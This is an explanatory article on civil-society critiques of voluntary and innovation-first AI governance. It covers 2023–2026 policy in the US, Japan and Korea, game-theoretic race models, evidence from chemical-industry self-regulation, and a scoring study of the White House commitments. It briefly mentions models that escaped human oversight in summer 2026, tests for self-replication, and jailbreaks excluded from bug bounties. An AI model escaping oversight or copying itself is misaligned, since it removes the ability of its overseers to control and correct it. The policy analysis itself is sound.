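# Civil-society critiques of voluntary and innovation-first AI governance

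## What these frameworks are and who criticises them

Since 2023, governments have often responded to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence with pledges, guidance and spending plans, and less often with rules that a court or regulator can enforce. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* cites the International AI Safety Report, according to which most risk-management efforts worldwide remain largely voluntary for AI companies. Many civil-society organisations object to this. Some worry about catastrophe and others about discrimination or unsafe products, and they do not always support each other's remedies, but they agree that companies should not decide for themselves how safe their AI has to be.

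### Enforcement and purpose

A voluntary framework is a set of AI safety practices that companies may adopt or drop without legal penalty. An innovation-first framework is a policy that aims mainly to speed up AI development and adoption, and keeps new restrictions to a minimum. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty, a court or a regulator. Voluntary and innovation-first policies often appear together, but the first term refers to a policy's legal force and the second to its purpose.

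In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. A regulator might impose the same requirements, and the signatories allowed that writing them into law could one day make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out.

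Japan's AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in May 2025, is a statute, but it requires much less of businesses than the American accord, which is not a law. The Government of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says the country wants to be "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". It also says businesses "shall cooperate" with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that this is a duty to make reasonable efforts, a common and non-binding device in Japanese legislation, and that the Act contains no penalties. Any pressure on companies comes through their reputations. The government can investigate and advise, and Japanese news outlets expect that it could publish the names of companies in serious cases.

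A law intended to promote AI can also include enforcement. South Korea's framework act of December 2024 is meant to build up the country's AI industry, but it also sets duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare and energy, with corrective orders and fines for breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. The European Union's AI Act is meant first to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and its fines range from €7.5 million to €35 million, or 1% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Korean maximum could be negligible for a large developer, so the size of a penalty matters as well as its existence.

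The clearest innovation-first document in the United States is the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which is not a statute. Construction Dive quotes its central claim, that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

### The case for voluntary measures

Defenders often call voluntary measures "soft law", in contrast to the hard law of statutes and regulations. Their most familiar argument is speed. When seven American companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar welcomed them in the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), arguing that soft law takes far less time to create and refine than legislation. Speed was still an argument in June 2026, when the White House set up a scheme for government testing of new models. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, praised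 the scheme on behalf of the America First Policy Institute because the tests would be "voluntary and timely". The Association for Competitive Technology's *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026) more bluntly expressed the industry's hope that the scheme would stay voluntary.

Soft law is also flexible. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* argues that a government can try out a soft-law programme and abandon it if it fails, whereas legislatures often enact hard law before anyone has agreed what it should require. It adds that governments set up soft-law programmes more often than any other kind of body does. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* argues that AI has too many uses for any group of agencies to staff the oversight of them all, and that most of these uses are not high-stakes anyway.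 It accepts government regulation for the small subset of uses, such as self-driving cars, where failures do acute harm. Critics would put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in that subset, and much of the disagreement is about which technologies belong there.

Peter Wildeford makes the most careful argument for learning before legislating in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He argues that lawmakers who regulate AI in advance have to guess at harms that researchers have barely studied and rely on new safeguards. If companies first try a practice voluntarily, lawmakers get evidence that it works before they write it into law. He cites aviation as a precedent, because airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations and federal regulators later built on them.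 As a warning, he cites America's environmental review law, under which full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and delay clean-energy projects that environmentalists want. He also argues that existing laws apply to AI in the meantime. For example, after a political consultant cloned President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, the communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 robocall law.

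The last argument is that a statute binds one country, while companies and governments anywhere can sign up to the same principles. More than 40 countries have endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* counts over 900 national policies and initiatives in line with those principles. This is decent evidence that governments borrow from soft law, but much weaker evidence that any company has changed its behaviour.

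Wildeford does not think voluntary commitments can be relied on for long. Companies can withdraw from them at any time, as Google did in 2025 when it formally dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Companies that keep their promises may also lose ground to rivals that do not. The aviation precedent assumes time and second chances. Airlines had decades, and after a dam collapse killed 78 people in Pennsylvania in 1911, the legislature was still there to pass the state's first dam safety law. If AI advances too fast for statutes to keep up, which is the defenders' best argument, it may also advance too fast for company practices to become industry norms and then law. How long voluntary measures should stand alone remains in dispute.

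### The objections and their vocabulary

The first objection is that nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. In a critique of the June 2026 order, the law and national security journal Just Security wrote that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

A second complaint, mostly about frontier models, is that these frameworks neglect catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. Laws often define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. GovAI's research paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) offered a rationale, arguing that models trained with far more computing power than any before them could prove able to design chemical weapons or evade human control. But the measure has problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight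 of AI Models* (May 2026) recommended that the government review developers rather than individual models, because a system's abilities now come from a base model, the computing power available to it and its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

Critics also object that companies run or choose the tests of their own products. The objection covers both pre-release evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it, and independent audits, in which a body the company does not control examines the company's safety practices. An audit result does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous, because the audit assesses the company's practices.

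Critics also say that voluntary frameworks settle nothing about liability, or legal responsibility for harm. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless. Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments can matter in negligence cases because courts look at what comparable companies do. A safety practice that spreads through the industry can become the standard by which a judge measures a company that hasn't adopted it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which published a model bill for strict liability that July, replies that "Victims can't prove what they can't see", because information about the relevant design and training decisions is held inside a few laboratories. That seems a fair reply as far as it goes, since an industry standard helps victims only if they can find out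 what the company did.

The fifth grievance is preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws. Critics fear that a weak national framework will wipe out stronger state rules. Business groups see preemption as a way to simplify regulation, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) welcomed a White House legislative framework in March 2026 as a way to avoid a "50-state patchwork". In Public Citizen's *Trump Releases 'Disgraceful' AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, co-president Robert Weissman called it a framework to protect large technology companies at ordinary Americans' expense.

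Finally, critics say that companies have too much influence over the drafting of policies that ought to restrain them. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, described the 2025 Action Plan as "written by Big Tech interests" in a statement in the institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*.

### Who the critics are, and where they part

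AI safety organisations put catastrophic risk first. The main ones here are the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, Encode (formerly the youth movement Encode Justice) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including the other three or their advocacy arms, asked for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". These groups tend to welcome partial measures and then ask for more. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the June 2026 order an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

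Technology-accountability and civil-rights groups start from the harm AI already does. They include AI Now, a research institute; the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations. In July 2026 the Leadership Conference (2026) wrote to a commission of House Democrats about software that has steered landlords away from qualified Black and Latino renters and wrongly cut off disabled people's benefits. It asked for mandatory bias testing, a right for individuals to sue, and "disparate impact" liability, under which people can sue over a discriminatory result without proving that anyone intended it. Two years earlier, AI Now and EPIC had contributed to Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), whose eleven priorities for Congress range from racial justice to climate change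 but do not include loss of control over AI.

Consumer groups, chiefly Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, treat AI as a product whose makers should have to show that it is safe. They are the most likely to join coalitions organised by other groups. Both signed the September letter to the Senate, and Public Citizen had also signed the Leadership Conference's letter.

Only three organisations signed both letters: Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Demand Progress Action. This is not evidence of hostility, since organisations stay off letters for many reasons. But the September letter does not mention discrimination, and the July letter does not mention catastrophe. The September signatories and the Leadership Conference both want audits, but the signatories want auditors to look for dangerous models and broken safety commitments, while the Leadership Conference wants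 them to look for unequal outcomes in housing, credit and jobs. A legislator could satisfy one letter in full without addressing most of the other.

AI Now disagrees with the safety organisations about more than priorities. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) argues that warnings of existential risk help the industry, because they make AI look all-powerful, feed the idea of an arms race with China and crowd out debate about AI's effects on society. AI Now also doubted that the industry was near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes humans across a wide range of tasks. It cited a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, and the September signatories could point to incidents from that summer in which models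 had escaped human oversight. AI Now's political argument holds up better, because who gains from talk of all-powerful AI does not depend on how powerful AI is. In Europe, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, is milder. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that extreme hopes and fears both distract from the question of who is responsible.

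On the safety side, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a 2023 open letter to Congress, described present versus future harms as a "false choice" and proposed one remedy for both. A federal body would license advanced AI systems, independent evaluators would test them for bias and for whether they could help with weapons of mass destruction, and developers would have to show that an advanced system was safe and fair before it could go into use.

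In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, West predicted that licensing would be a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies would get their licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when things went wrong. Her fear is reasonable if a company can get a licence by filling in forms. It applies less to the scheme in the open letter, where independent evaluators test the system and the developer has to prove its case, though a regulator too close to the industry could reduce even that to paperwork. The two camps' positions on liability have since become closer. The Future of Life Institute wants to spare victims from having to prove carelessness, and the Leadership Conference wants to spare them from having to prove intent, in both cases because the proof is so hard to get.

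## Why critics expected promises between competitors to fail

There were reasons to doubt voluntary AI promises before developers made them. By 2023, economists had spent two decades measuring what self-regulation achieved in other dangerous industries, and a few AI researchers had worked out in theory how competing developers would treat safety.

### Harm to others and the race to be first

An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, as when a factory pollutes its neighbours' river. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied the idea to AI while all three were at OpenAI. Biased software for deciding who stays in jail before trial, for example, harms the defendants more than the court that bought it. Customers, lawsuits and regulators normally give companies reasons to make products safe,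 but Askell and colleagues thought all three were weak in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as they can't judge aviation software. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to blame on one company, and a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe may give it too little weight. There was also very little regulation aimed at AI in 2019.

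Competition adds a separate problem, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

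Armstrong and colleagues consider a race in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the importance of capability relative to safety. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 80 percent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and merging them.

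In this model, teams cut corners on safety even though a disaster would ruin the team that caused it along with everyone else. Knowing more can also make them more reckless. If the two teams in the first example can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader takes more risks when a rival is close behind. This is a reason for caution about publishing how advanced one's AI systems are, but it doesn't justify keeping safety precautions secret, since the model does not cover what happens when rivals can inspect those precautions.

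The argument depends on a large reward for being first. Askell and colleagues concede that the reward may be small in AI, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and sometimes do better. They also note that drug companies profit from speed but don't generally race to the bottom on safety, which they attribute to regulation, liability and market pressure that have already made selling unsafe drugs expensive.

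### An illustration: care or haste

Two developers each choose between care and haste. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell gives the first developer's payoff, then its rival's.

| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes care** | 50, 50 | 20, 75 |
| **Developer hurries** | 75, 20 | 45, 45 |

If its rival is careful, a developer earns 75 by hurrying and 50 by being careful. If its rival hurries, the developer earns 45 by hurrying and 20 by being careful. It earns 25 more by hurrying in both cases, so both developers hurry and earn 45 each, when they could have earned 50 each by being careful. Both would be willing to promise to be careful, but each would then earn more by breaking the promise.

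A penalty above 25 for haste makes care the better choice. With a penalty of 30, a hasty developer nets 45 against a careful rival, when being careful would earn it 50, and 15 against a hasty rival, when being careful would earn it 20. The penalty must be larger if developers don't expect to be caught every time. If a regulator catches only one breach in four, it must exceed 100. The table also doesn't include harm to the public. Mutual haste lowers the two developers' combined payoff by 10, and their choice stays the same however much it harms everyone else.

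The result assumes that the developers choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and that being the only hasty developer is very profitable. Under these payoffs, trust doesn't help, because haste earns 25 more even against a rival that is certain to be careful. If a lone hasty developer earned 45 instead of 75, it would do better to match a careful rival, and a developer that trusted its rival enough would keep its promise. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five things that help competitors cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: more to gain from cooperating together, less to lose from being the only one who cooperates, less to gain from cheating, and more to lose if everyone cheats.

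Repeated dealings can help too. Suppose each developer is careful until the other hurries, then hurries from then on. Cheating brings in an extra 25 once but loses 5 in every later round, so promises hold only if the chance of each further round is at least five in six. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the chance has to be about 91 percent. Shared monitoring shortens that delay, which makes promises easier to keep. A bad reputation works like a penalty if the hasty developer loses more than 25 in business. None of this helps much if a single round could decide the race, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-time game.

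### What the chemical industry's promises achieved

Chemical manufacturers had a strong collective reason to behave well. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, people blamed the whole industry, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded themselves every year, no outsider had to check the grades, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

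The best-known test of the programme, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study found no evidence that the programme helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

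In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that few plants had joined or left during the study, which gave that last test little to measure. They also wanted to know whether the programme slowed members' pollution cuts or attracted firms that found pollution hard to cut. To separate the two, they predicted membership from the circumstances of a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might push the company to join without directly changing what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. In the published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimate from 3,278 plants that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year.

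The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. This finding is less certain, because the estimate dropped to 0.66 when they matched similar plants, and the larger estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

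The explanation in the slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* closely fits the externality argument. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs for a company, and managers can prevent many accidents just by paying attention. Cutting pollution takes new equipment, and the savings mostly go to other people. If AI developers behave the same way, they will keep the promises that protect their own business and neglect those that protect outsiders.

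The industry replied to King and Lenox that the programme had changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defence of it that mentions a modernised management system and third-party checks on a new security programme. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, got the same result for accidents at 1,136 facilities. These findings are awkward for critics of voluntary AI frameworks as well as for defenders, because many critics want independent audits.

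Certification has a better record elsewhere. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* evaluated thousands of American factories and found that ISO 14001, an independently verified environmental management standard, attracted cleaner companies, which then improved further. Responsible Care drew in the heavier polluters, which may explain part of the difference.

Wider reviews of promises without enforcement are mostly discouraging. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides studied more than 30,000 firms and found that companies outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7 percent better than participants, according to the trade magazine Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 such programmes. They call the earlier research inconclusive and argue that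 results depend on how rigorously a programme is run. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King believes that effective programmes have impartial checks and an outside threat from either campaigners or a government ready to regulate.

### Nuclear power and aviation

American nuclear operators had that outside threat. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and spreads good practice, and Askell and colleagues report that it has a better reputation than Responsible Care. They suggest this is because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, can monitor the institute's work and punish offenders. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They add that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition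 between them. The institute's success is therefore weak evidence of how rivals in a fast race would behave without a regulator.

Governments also decide how much risk these industries may run. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares these limits. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that of a large radioactive release below one in a million. France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one. In American aviation, critical system failures must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers and asks operators to prove that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it was worth. In each case operators must demonstrate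 safety and undergo repeated inspections, whereas AI developers largely define both the dangers and the responses themselves.

AI regulators could not just adopt the same numbers. Engineers can estimate how often a valve or pump fails, but Askell and colleagues described the ability to measure an AI system's expected harms as extremely limited. The British approach would be easier to copy because it makes the company prove its case without requiring agreement on a probability first.

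### When voluntary commitments can work

Some theorists have defended voluntary commitments with the same kind of mathematics. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that takes safety precautions spends money and moves more slowly. One that skips them moves s times as fast but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If that risk is below 1 − 1/s, both developers are better off skipping precautions. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), they take precautions without any prompting. Each developer prefers to skip precautions, even though both would gain from taking them, only when the risk is between these two values. With s = 1.5, the value used in most of the simulations, that range is 33 to 78 percent.

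A regulator who punishes all haste will therefore suppress some risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, especially if punishment is easy and effective. The regulator could avoid this by punishing haste only when the risk is in the middle range, but early in a technology's life nobody knows how large the risk is.

Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise, with the promise taking effect only if both sign. A developer that refuses may hurry without punishment, while one that signs and then hurries faces a sanction from its rival or an institution such as the European Union. Refusing doesn't bring an easy win, because a developer willing to sign will also hurry if its rival refuses. In their simulations, where developers copy whichever strategy is doing best, this arrangement lets developers keep hurrying when the risk is low and makes them hurry less when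 it is in the middle range.

The care-or-haste game shows why an agreement with penalties can work. If both developers sign and the penalty for cheating is above 25, each earns 50. If either refuses, both hurry and each earns 45. Signing is in each developer's own interest, so nobody has to force them to do it.

The result depends mostly on the sanction, though. In the main simulations, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the pace of a careful developer, and when punishment is less efficient, some developers sign and cheat. Rivals might struggle to impose such a harsh penalty on each other because, as King and Lenox note, competition law often limits how an industry can punish its own members. Han and colleagues call these promises "binding agreements" and suggest enforcing them by contract. Companies would be free to stay out but would be penalised for breaking their word, so the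 proposal is a poor defence of frameworks that companies can abandon without penalty.

The model also leaves out harm to the public. In the simulations, a disaster only wipes out the hasty developer's winnings, so a 30 percent chance of one can count as a risk worth taking. If the model counted outsiders' losses, haste would benefit society in a narrower range of cases, and possibly in none if the disaster were a catastrophe. The simulations also cover only agreements between two developers. With more developers, a pact that takes effect only when everyone signs gives each company a veto, while a pact that goes ahead without the holdouts leaves its members racing against rivals who promised nothing.

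## The White House commitments of 2023 and whether companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to a set of safety promises about their AI. The promises carried no penalties, so they became an early test of whether AI developers would do better than the chemical manufacturers had.

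### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised to "red-team" their models, partly with outside experts, by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses and dangerous abilities. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another. For security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. For trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what models can and can't do, prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

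Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded everything then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it meant the frontier as of July 2023, the promises would cover more models as the technology improved. If the frontier moved with each release, a company could launch a model slightly weaker than the best one available, and the promises would not apply to it.

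The White House's second round of commitments, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. That made more sense for a company like Adobe, whose models might never surpass OpenAI's. The new text was also looser in places. Red-teamers had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and companies, which write their own contracts, would share information only in ways consistent with those contracts.

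Neither version set deadlines or named anyone to check compliance. The White House called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### First reactions

Most outside groups welcomed the announcement and asked for laws to follow it. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". EPIC also wrote in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House gave no method for holding the companies accountable. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told Common Dreams that the promises were "a welcome step" but that she wanted "enforceable accountability measures". Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher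 who writes about existential risk, called them "modest, but necessary".

Some reactions were harsher. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech*, Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation called the commitment "toothless" and predicted that everything would "continue on essentially as normal". James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media said that many technology companies historically "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*).

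Critics disagreed about the process. PBS NewsHour's *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders* reports that Amba Kak of AI Now objected to "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised Biden, saw "good stuff" in the process but considered the content a "mixed bag". He also thought voluntary efforts helped show that guardrails need not end innovation, a benefit that doesn't depend on enforcement.

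The most practical proposals came from Morar and Trivedi (2023) of New America's Open Technology Institute. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, they found the White House commitments vague on accountability, enforcement and timing. They wanted target dates for watermarks and public reports, independent audits, and consequences that companies and civil society would agree on in advance. Without dates, they argued, companies under competitive pressure would have little reason to put transparency first.

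### The problem of checking a vague promise

A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, concluded that most of the companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He gave the example of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounties that excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its safeguards. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he says "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

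This objection is different from the lack of penalties. A regulator that could impose large fines would still struggle to punish a company for a weak bug bounty if the rule only required a bug bounty. The same problem came up when an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The claim is alarming if true, but the commitments don't say how long testing should take or what result should stop a release.

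The more specific wording was easier to check. The White House text lists a model's ability to copy itself among the risks that red-teamers should examine, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. An outsider could settle this factual dispute by looking at the tests.

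Defenders value the loose wording for its flexibility, and several people told Transformer that the promises gave policymakers prototypes of possible rules. But companies could choose how to test for self-replication and still be required to say whether they had tested for it. Policymakers also learn little from these prototypes if they can't see the results. Grant Fergusson of EPIC complained that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know what the testers had looked for or what they had found.

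### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

To make the promises checkable, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words from the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company got a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described.

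The researchers used documents available by 31 December 2024, including technical reports, safety policies and blog posts. They also used an AI search tool to find more, and reviewed the links themselves. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76 percent, and all four researchers discussed the rest. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce about 50 percent agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous commitments and uneven company documents.

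The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators:

- The company has security controls specifically for its model weights. General good practice in cybersecurity doesn't count.
- It has a programme for detecting insider threats to its models or AI services.
- It restricts access to the weights to staff who need them for their jobs.

Microsoft and OpenAI earned points for security controls and restricted access. Anthropic earned points for security controls and its insider-threat programme, but not for restricted access, because its policy described access management without specifically applying it to model weights. Amazon and Google earned one point each.

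The average scores for each commitment varied widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

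The paper's abstract gives a lower average score for model weights, 17 percent rather than 23, and counts 11 companies with zero rather than 10. The difference is due to Palantir, which gets full marks in the detailed scores because the researchers don't consider it a frontier developer. Giving it zero instead produces the abstract's figures.

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 52 percent in the abstract and 53 percent in the detailed scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies 39 percent.

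Some of these scores are inflated. Companies whose main models don't produce audio or images got all four points for labelling such content, which is largely why the labelling average is so high. Palantir earned seven of its 14 points for promises that did not apply to it. Without the indicators that didn't apply, Nvidia's score falls from 50 to 42 percent, and the average for all 16 companies drops to just under half. The companies that do make audio or images still averaged 84 percent on labelling, so they seem to have kept that promise fairly well.

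### What the scores can and cannot show

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, though they may well have. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

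A score of zero is therefore stronger evidence of neglect for some commitments than for others. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights, since details could help a thief, and they have a strong commercial interest in protecting the weights anyway, so the low average for that commitment is weak evidence of neglect. But a bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero there have less excuse.

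The clearest failing is in public reporting, which was itself one of the commitments. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published evaluations of severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, for their flagship model. The companies have some defence even here, because they had promised to publish such results only as far as was responsible, and the researchers did not establish that each flagship model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

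The method can also be too generous, because it relies on companies' own statements. OpenAI got both points for its bug bounty based on its 2023 announcement, which the researchers read as covering problems with its models. Stein-Perlman had concluded in 2024 that the bounty excluded such problems. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

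The study also can't show what the commitments changed. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) observed that many AI companies were already red-teaming when they signed. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September ones 42.5 percent. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the promises suited its businesses better, not because it signed earlier, since both groups had at least 15 months to act.

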